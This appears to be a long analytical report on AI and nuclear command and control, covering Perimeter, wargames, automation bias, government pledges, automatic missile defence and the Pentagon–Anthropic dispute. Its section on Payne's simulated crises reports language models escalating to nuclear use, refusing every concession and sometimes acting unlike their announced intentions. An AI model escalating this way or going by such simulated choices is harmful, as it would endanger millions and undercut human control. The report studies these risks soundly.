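In Yarynich's account, Perimeter does not normally have the ability to start a launch, and a retaliatory strike would involve several steps:

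1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system, which gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, shocks in the ground and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the military leadership.
4. If it detects explosions and has lost contact, a few officers in a deep bunker gain the power to launch the command rockets.

Requiring both reported explosions and lost communications before retaliating is much safer than acting on either alone. Suppose that in a crisis the sensors have a 1 per cent chance of reporting explosions that did not happen, and the communication links have a 2 per cent chance of failing at the same time for an unrelated reason. The two errors would coincide in only one crisis in 5,000. If a single fault could cause both errors, the protection would be much weaker.

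The officers in the bunker are the remaining human check, and it is uncertain how much protection they add. They would not have seen what happened above ground. They would rely on the same equipment that had given them the power to fire, so a false reading could mislead all of them at once, just as a mistaken order would mislead every missile crew that received it.

Accounts also differ on how automated Perimeter is. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but that the leadership did not adopt it, while some Western writers describe Perimeter as able to start a nuclear war without human involvement. The evidence for the human role is fairly detailed, but it comes from a small group of insiders whose accounts outsiders cannot check against the equipment.

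The system's present state is even less certain. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. His statement does not show whether officers still have to act, or whether Russia has changed the conditions.

Yarynich thought Perimeter could make a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the attack was real. Winnefeld uses almost the same reasoning for his plan, "decide under attack", but he insists that enemies must know about it. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could have calmed Soviet leaders but not deterred an American president who had never heard of it.

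### What players do when command is in doubt

No government has faced an attempt at nuclear decapitation, so researchers have to study the choice in games. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. About 16 per cent of players said they had nuclear expertise.

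Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country facing an equally strong nuclear rival. In the first crisis, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and moved in its security forces. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from 16 actions, wrote a plan and then answered surveys about their reasons. Some teams played only the first crisis.

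The researchers randomly gave teams different information about nuclear command. Some learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the rival's ability to launch. Others learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. Some teams had both the weapon and the weakness, and some had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
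|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only about eight teams (9 per cent) did in the second. All of those teams had the cyber weapon. If about half of all teams had it and it made no difference, the chance that all eight would have it is about one in 250, so the result is unlikely to be an accident. The gap between 11 and 21 per cent is much less reliable, because it depends on two or three teams.

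A weakness in their own command system did not push teams into firing first, contrary to what many theories of decapitation predict. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

Many teams looked for ways to retaliate without the central command system. One gave lower-level commanders permission to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues do not count the teams that chose predelegation or automation, so the game is evidence that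 the temptation exists but not of how common it is.

Players were also strongly drawn to attacking the enemy's command system. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness of their own. More than 30 per cent of teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. Teams often combined it with plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces by other means. These results support the fear that a fragile command system invites attack, and suggest that confidence in the attacker may be a greater danger than panic in the defender.

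The game may exaggerate both reactions. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. The teams also had no live opponent, so players who gave away launch authority never had to deal with a false report or an officer who misunderstood the conditions. They did not have to keep the arrangement in place for years, as the American government did with Furtherance.

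### What a surviving submarine still needs

Survivable forces remove most of the need to fire quickly, but somebody with authority still has to survive and reach them. Waiting gives an order more chances to get through damaged communications. If an order has a 10 per cent chance of getting through in any one hour after an attack, and the failures are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of getting through at least once in a day and a more than 99.9 per cent chance within three days. A link useless for launching under attack could therefore be good enough for a submarine that can wait.

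More time does not help if nobody can send the order. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an attack kills everyone with the authority to order retaliation or destroys every copy of the codes, the chance of retaliation cannot exceed 80 per cent, however long the submarines wait. The most urgent investments are then scattered command posts, a clear line of succession and a reliable way for successors to prove their identity.

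A government's communication needs also depend on what it wants to do after the first strike. Blair recalls exercises simulating a two-day war, in which crews received several rounds of orders with pauses for negotiation, and the command system always worked. Sending one order to retaliate is far easier than directing a limited war in stages, so a force that only has to retaliate once can tolerate much worse damage to its communication links.

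Schneider recommends either building more command posts and links, which is safer but expensive, or protecting a few central ones, which is cheaper but fails badly if the protection fails. Having more posts also makes it easier to keep joint approval. In this section's opening example, requiring two of four posts to agree left a 69 per cent chance of a reply. With ten posts, each still having an even chance of surviving, requiring two to agree would leave a 99 per cent chance. The surviving posts might need hours to contact each other and agree, which is too slow for the silo missiles but not for submarines at sea. But if all ten relied on the same satellites or software, one successful attack could disable them all.

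## AI in warning and nuclear decision-making

Shared software can mislead command posts as well as disable them. If ten posts rely on one program for their picture of an attack, a fault in it can show all ten the same false attack, and their agreement is no further evidence that the attack is real. Governments now have to decide how much of the attack assessment to leave to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. AI could change a nuclear decision without controlling any weapon, because a leader with a few minutes to decide depends almost entirely on what the warning system and the advisers report.

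### What is in use and what is still a plan

Herbert Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) seems to contradict him. It reports that the 30 officials, academics and other specialists at a workshop thought AI was already part of early warning and signal processing.

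The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as AI. The workshop participants counted "classic AI", which follows programmed rules, and said that the United States uses it to combine warning data from several command centres. They thought the country was probably only exploring machine learning, and could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Under the broad definition, AI has been used in nuclear warning for decades. *On the Precipice* (2026), a study by former Pentagon space adviser Peter Hays, describes air-defence computers that processed radar data in the 1950s and satellites that automatically recognised missile exhaust by the 1970s.

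The newer publicly known projects mostly concern sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project shows that such software already supplies information to the president's warning conference.

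Scharre and Depp (2026), two specialists in military AI, say work also continues on using AI to protect NC3 networks from hackers. At the Pentagon, they say, nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Maintenance is the least disputed use. Programs can predict which parts of an aircraft or missile are about to fail, and a wrong prediction usually wastes a spare part.

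AI decision support is still mostly a proposal. Hays describes possible programs that could model how an enemy would react to each American move and point out options that officers had overlooked. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but added that he still needed data scientists to carry out this plan.

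Isabelle Williams writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Her examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they do not establish that nuclear staffs use the same tools. But some satellites, networks and analysts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and software bought for conventional use could reach nuclear planners without anyone deciding that it should.

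The workshop participants said that much of the American command system is too old to run modern AI, which gives designers some time to choose where AI belongs. They also knew of no American guidance or agreed measures for judging a proposal to add AI.

### Minutes gained and minutes spent

AI could shorten some of the procedure that follows a missile warning. If software cut the three-minute assessment in Blair's schedule to one minute, the president could have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. In the earlier model, those two extra minutes would reduce the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline from 9.7 to 5 per cent.

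Software that resolved alarms faster would help more. If it cut the average time to resolve an alarm from three minutes to two, and the president still had seven minutes, only 3 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved at the deadline. AI may therefore help a president most by finding the faulty sensor sooner, even if the briefing starts no earlier.

The danger is that armed forces will use the saved minutes to act faster. Hays describes a Pentagon programme to link sensors, weapons and command posts so that American forces can operate "inside adversary decision cycles", that is, act before the enemy has worked out what is happening. This aim is sensible in a conventional battle but a bad one if the enemy is trying to work out whether a nuclear attack has begun.

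Two rivals could each buy software that saves two minutes in assessing a warning, and also use AI to find targets and prepare strikes faster, giving the other three minutes' less notice of an attack. Both leaders would then have one minute less to decide than before. Neither could safely give up the warning software while the other kept its faster strike forces, although both would be better off if neither had bought any of these systems.

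Decision time can also shrink even if the enemy does nothing different. Workshop participants worried that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions. A president who hears in the first minute that a program has reported an attack with 98 per cent confidence may see no reason to use the remaining six minutes. Cotton's phrase about accelerating human decisions doesn't make clear whether he wants only faster analysis, to preserve time for thought, or faster thought as well.

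The participants pointed out that governments can gain time in other ways, some perhaps less risky. For example, keeping missile submarines far from each other's coasts, as in the calculation by Barrett and colleagues, needs no new software.

### What a warning program might miss

Agahi suggests that a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that reveal a broken instrument. The second use addresses a real weakness, because a faulty chip caused one of the worst American false alarms.

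The existing procedures are hard to improve on. Officers passed only six of the 999 first-level alarms from 1977 to 1983 to the second level, whereas a program that wrongly passed 1 per cent would have passed about ten. A program might do much better than that, but nobody can train or test it on a real nuclear attack, because none has happened since missiles came into service. It would have to learn from test launches, space flights, old false alarms and simulations. Lin stresses that people can recognise a program's bad answers only if they can check them against the truth, and for a large missile attack they would have only a guess about what one would look like.

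A program can also detect a launch correctly but misjudge whether it is an attack. In 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a rocket, but people misinterpreted it. Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context, which a program built to read sensors may lack.

Lin uses the example of a 1979 false alarm caused by a training scenario. He argues that an AI asked to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains exactly the data an attack would produce. This is true only if the AI received nothing but the contaminated data. If it were connected directly to the satellites and radars, it could have checked the displays against them, as the duty officers did. The officers were protected by having a source of information that the error had not reached, and routing every sensor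 through one program for speed would remove that protection.

### Why a human approver may not be a second check

Most plans for AI in NC3 require a person to accept the program's assessment before anyone acts on it. This is nominally joint approval by a human and a machine, but it works only if the person would notice when the machine was wrong, and people are often bad at this. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking for oneself. It leads people both to miss problems the computer has not reported and to follow its instructions when other evidence contradicts them.

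In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had been told that the other instruments were completely reliable and those instruments contradicted it.

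A warning officer who behaved like those students would add very little. Suppose a program wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 doubtful events. An officer who judged independently and made the same mistake once in 100 would catch 99 per cent of these errors, leaving one false report in every 100,000 events. An officer who accepted 65 per cent of the errors would catch only about a third, leaving one false report in about every 1,500 events.

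Adding a second person may not prevent errors caused by relying on an automated aid. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss what the aid had missed. This is a problem for a system that relies so heavily on pairs of officers, because it suggests that a computer can lead both officers to make the same mistake.

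These were students in a laboratory, with nothing at stake. Warning officers train constantly, know that most alarms are false, and may be more suspicious. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. They found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training can therefore increase over-reliance if it stops when officers feel familiar with a program but don't yet know how it fails.

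Distrust is also risky, because an officer who ignores every machine warning would ignore a correct one. The aim is a human judgement that depends on different evidence from the machine's, and commands can arrange for that in several ways. Officers can record their own assessment before they see the program's. The program can read the satellites while people read the radar. A command could also let the program lower confidence in a warning but never raise it. It could then report a broken sensor and stop a false alarm, while a report of an attack would still need two sources that people had checked. The program's mistakes would lead to a failure to launch promptly rather than a mistaken launch, and a country with submarines at sea can bear the former much more easily.

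### Twenty-one simulated crises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a further problem if staff use them to suggest options in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behave when they play the leader. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

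The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers that ranked them. Any nuclear step, including an alert or a threat, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being pushed one to three steps higher by accident. The opponent could not tell when this had happened.

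In every game, at least one side used nuclear signalling, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and in 95 per cent of games both sides did. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached or exceeded a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
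|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high because Payne's ladder ranks a threat against cities above a limited nuclear strike. A model that made such a threat without firing could therefore be counted as having used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

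After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down to a lower level only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions.

### What the deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine games had no deadline in the scenario and could run to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether there was a deadline.

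| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances | 6 | 8 |
| Passed the mark for tactical use | 17% | 100% |
| Typical highest step (median) | Moving tactical weapons forward | Between a strategic threat and a final warning |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The model signalled and showed restraint when there was no deadline, and lost, but it escalated sharply as defeat approached when there was one. In one game it acted cautiously for 18 turns, then on the nineteenth chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, described in its output as "strictly limited". An accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

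Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came about in this way. It had chosen lower steps, and the accident rule moved it up to all-out war, although some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as its choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which each side feared a first strike. Payne takes GPT-5.2's stopping short as a sign that its training still restrained it. This offers only limited reassurance, because in the other game it had picked the step just below all-out war, where any accident would start one. It thereby accepted a risk of between one in 20 and one in seven, so the result can hardly be blamed on bad luck.

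The change in GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If deadlines had made no difference, and each appearance were independent, a split as extreme as one in six against eight in eight would arise about once in 330 tries. But Payne concedes that he cannot separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening plots. In one, the players read that the enemy might launch within hours and that only "decisive nuclear action" could save them. In another, they read that defeat meant the end of their regime and that they must consider every option. A fairer test would give the same model the same crisis with and without a time limit.

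The rules may also have encouraged the models to escalate. A side that acted more aggressively than its opponent generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side could even win by launching an all-out nuclear war, provided the other did not launch one on the same turn, whereas real leaders would have to live with the aftermath. A model that never conceded was partly following a sound strategy for the game.

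Payne had no human players for comparison. Teams of people in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues used nuclear weapons in only about 9 per cent of their second crises, but they played a different scenario under different rules. Payne also ran only 21 games, and he expected newer models to replace the three he tested soon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

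The games cannot predict how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike, but they do show that a model's caution in one setting is poor evidence of its caution in another. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Even so, a staff could test a model in slow exercises, find it restrained, and then consult it with only ten minutes to decide, when its advice would be most likely to change. Anyone who wants to use a model near a nuclear decision should at least test it under a deadline.

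### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Their promises cover different parts of the chain from sensor to weapon.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Which actions are critical, and what the human must be able to check |
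| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, intelligence, planning and any way to verify it |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Safeguards on weapons, checks that orders are genuine, and human action in carrying them out | Any explicit rule for warning or advice, and any ban |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of the whole NC3 system, including parts that use AI | Legal force, and the consent of most nuclear-armed states |

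The American policy is broader than many summaries suggest, because the word "informing" covers the analysis that reaches the president. Cotton repeated the policy almost word for word in 2025, so it outlasted the administration that wrote it. Its weakness is the phrase "in the loop", which also describes an officer who clicks to accept whatever the program reports. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this kind of approval may be a poor safeguard.

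The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi matters mostly because China joined it. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step that still needs much work. Britain has promised to keep its weapons under human political control whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems, and France has endorsed wording close to the American policy. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has not made such a statement. In October 2026 India told a UN committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, as reported in The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. The Indian delegate also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

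In section 1638, Congress stated as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", a principle that forbids no particular system. A 2023 bill by Senator Markey, Representative Lieu and others would have gone further by barring federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control. The bill covered only the launch, and Congress did not pass it.

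The UN resolution extends furthest back along the command chain towards the sensors, but the states with most of the nuclear weapons voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan did not. Three of the six had already promised to keep human control over their own weapons, so a vote against the resolution need not mean opposition to human control. But they were evidently unwilling to let the General Assembly make demands about the whole command system. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, argues that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution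 can do.

Stricter agreements would be hard to check. Lin thinks that even highly intrusive inspections could not reliably confirm how a country uses AI in its nuclear forces. Software is harder to verify than a physical object such as a code lock, because a country could change the software the day after an inspection.

### How much danger remains

Some specialists see little risk that AI will ever give the order to launch. Lin says no serious proposal would let a computer make that decision, and he calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. Some officials at the workshop thought the people who run NC3 are too risk-averse to trust it with AI. There is some historical support for this view, since by most accounts even the Soviet leadership kept officers in Perimeter when it could have had a fully automatic system. Presidents have also guarded their nuclear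 authority against generals and Congress, and they have no obvious reason to give it to software.

This argument is convincing about the order itself in ordinary times. It is less convincing for a government that fears decapitation, because an automatic reply would still happen if the leader were killed. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because people then have less chance to back out. A leader might therefore give up some control to deter an attack. Workshop participants also feared that states would assume a rival had connected its sensors to its missiles, whether or not it had.

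The greater worry is that a leader will still make the decision but no longer be able to judge it. Hays warns that an enemy could corrupt a program's training data, and that allies who share data could spread a false alarm from one system to another. Williams asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must. Agahi points to the 2026 war with Iran, in which the US military used AI to find targets much faster. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Whatever part software played in that strike, a faster process leaves less time to discover errors in the intelligence.

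AI that defends networks could also cause trouble, even when working as intended. It might disconnect a warning sensor because it detects signs of a possible intrusion. NORAD's planners once treated the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack, so officers would need to know at once that their own software had disconnected the sensor.

Lin takes these indirect dangers seriously. He describes an enemy using AI to find missile submarines, which would weaken the force that lets a country wait safely before responding. He also describes an AI with permission to attack satellites in a conventional war, which might destroy some that also serve nuclear forces. He disagrees with the more worried writers mostly about where to look for danger. He would judge each use of AI separately, and considers a use safer if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and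 operators can isolate the program when it fails. Maintenance easily meets these conditions, while a program that summarises an incoming attack for the president meets almost none of them.

Williams wants governments to commission fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. She argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, particularly that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them fully. Reviewers could trace which warnings depend on the same program, feed simulated attacks into the system without telling the operators, and measure how often people overrule a wrong assessment. A country would benefit from such a review even if its rivals refused to do the same, so the difficulty of verifying a treaty is no reason to wait.

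The commission that Jeane Kirkpatrick led in 1992 shows that outsiders can change a nuclear system despite the doubts of the service that runs it. But the submarine safes it recommended did not enter full service until 1997. A software supplier may replace a model several times in five years, so people with the authority to switch off an AI program would have to review it again whenever it changed.

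## Automatic missile defence and limits built into AI models

Some defences must fire before anyone could review the computer's report. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the waves from a radar 15 metres above the sea until the missile is about 25 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in a little over 80 seconds, and one flying at two and a half times the speed of sound takes about 30 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot and four of the faster missiles arrive together, the last approval comes too late.

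Since the 1980s, armed forces have had machines that can fire without waiting for human approval. Two American examples are Aegis, which links the radars and missiles of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, a lorry-mounted system that the Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Both let operators choose how much to leave to the computer.

### Approving each shot or supervising the machine

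On an Aegis ship, much of the human judgement comes before the attack. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how officers write rules for which objects the computer should treat as threats, based on details such as speed, height and direction. They can decide themselves whether to fire or let the ship fire at anything that matches the rules. Either way, the ship cannot fire until someone turns a key that releases its weapons, and turning the key back stops further launches.

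A Patriot battery offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator must approve the shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Crews need automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond.

Switching to automatic mode gives permission to fire in advance, as Eisenhower's predelegation did. It is far less dangerous, because the machine can shoot only at nearby objects in the air, and the people who gave permission are still at their consoles and can withdraw it. But their supervision is a safeguard only if they notice a mistake within seconds.

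Having a person approve each shot does not guarantee a good decision either. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain gave the order after crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

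During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Britain's board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the criteria. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

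The board also blamed the way the Army had prepared the battery. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked much of the information that other units had. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

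On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Scharre recounts that the Patriot system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers, to save time in case an order to fire followed. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers removed the last thing stopping it from firing, and it launched two missiles.

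A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's identification equipment had worked poorly, that units had not shared a common picture of the air, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control. On the task force's figures, Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The task force judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

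The missile crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the launch, but nobody specifically approved the launch against the F/A-18, so neither human approval nor automatic firing was safe by itself. In both cases the computer had misclassified a friendly aircraft, and the people involved had little independent information to correct the error.

### How much a wrong shot costs

Whether to let a machine fire depends on how often its targets are real and what each mistake costs. Suppose a share q of the objects that meet the firing criteria are real missiles. Waiting for approval lets a real missile through with probability r, and that missile kills H people on average. A wrong shot kills F people, and an approving officer would prevent a share s of wrong shots. Automatic fire then causes fewer deaths if

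q × r × H > (1 − q) × s × F

If r is 50 per cent, H is 40 sailors, F is the two people in an aircraft and s is 35 per cent, automatic fire is better when more than about 3.4 per cent of the objects are real missiles. The value for s is roughly the share of wrong recommendations that the students in the automation-bias experiment rejected. For a ship under attack by a salvo, the share of real missiles is well above 3.4 per cent. For Patriot crews in 2003, it was far below that among objects that flew like aircraft, because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout the invasion.

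A sensible commander would therefore allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else. As the F/A-18 case shows, this rule can fail if the computer puts an object in the wrong category. Commanders can add conditions that do not depend on the computer, such as keeping friendly aircraft out of an area or leaving automatic mode on only while an attack is likely.

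The same comparison leads to the opposite conclusion for nuclear retaliation, because a wrong launch could kill millions and a country with submarines at sea loses much less by waiting. An interceptor is about as hard to take back as a nuclear missile, so irreversibility alone cannot determine the right constraint. The choice also has to account for both the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of not acting in time.

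### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy makes a similar distinction in Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes systems whose operators watch and can intervene, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode counts.

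The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must pass realistic tests and a legal review. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive that senior review in an urgent military need. The 2023 version exempts four groups from it:

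- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or mass attacks, and aim at objects rather than people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again by aiming at objects;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

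An Aegis system defending its own ship closely fits the second exemption, because it acts against incoming weapons over a limited area and the crew can stop it.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the original directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, contrary to what many people believe. The 2023 revision did not change this. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limit on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate" level of judgement is or who decides. The vagueness allows the level to vary with the situation, since the right level for a ship under missile attack would be reckless for a drone searching a town, but it also leaves the Pentagon to judge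 its own compliance.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied forces, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced operators' control. Hurried preparation leaves in place the kind of faults seen in the Tornado case, such as faults in crew training and untailored threat criteria. In the week the 90 days ran out, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as unfinished.

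### The hypothetical missile attack

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had kept autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans out of its contracts with the Pentagon. Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the different kinds. Under the Pentagon's definition, automatic missile defence is an autonomous weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover automatic missile defence, the least controversial kind, unless the contract made an exception.

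*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an exchange in early December 2025 between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and an Anthropic model could stop them, and asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view said Anthropic had offered an exception for missile defence.

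*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a defence official's account of the meeting. The official said it took place in January 2026 and that the hypothetical attack involved a single intercontinental missile, and summarised Amodei's reply as an offer to work something out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this account of his reply "patently false". A spokesman said that every version of the contract terms the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

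No transcript is public, and the accounts disagree about the date, the weapon and Amodei's answer. They could describe two different conversations, although the Post treats the meeting it describes as the one Albergotti reported. Both sides could also be partly right if Amodei offered an exception for missile defence and a telephone call for unforeseen cases.

The difference between those two offers matters because only one depends on a call to the company. In Blair's account, staff often failed to reach the president's own advisers during a simulated or suspected attack, so they could hardly count on reaching a company executive. An exception written into the contract takes no time during an attack because the parties agree on it in peacetime, just as an Aegis crew writes its rules before a battle.

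The example was also odd for a language model. Aegis and Patriot had for decades before Claude existed used purpose-built software to track objects and calculate where to intercept them. A language model would more plausibly help with slower work around missile defence, such as planning where to put batteries. According to Anthropic, the military had used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyberwarfare.

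### From the deadline to the courts

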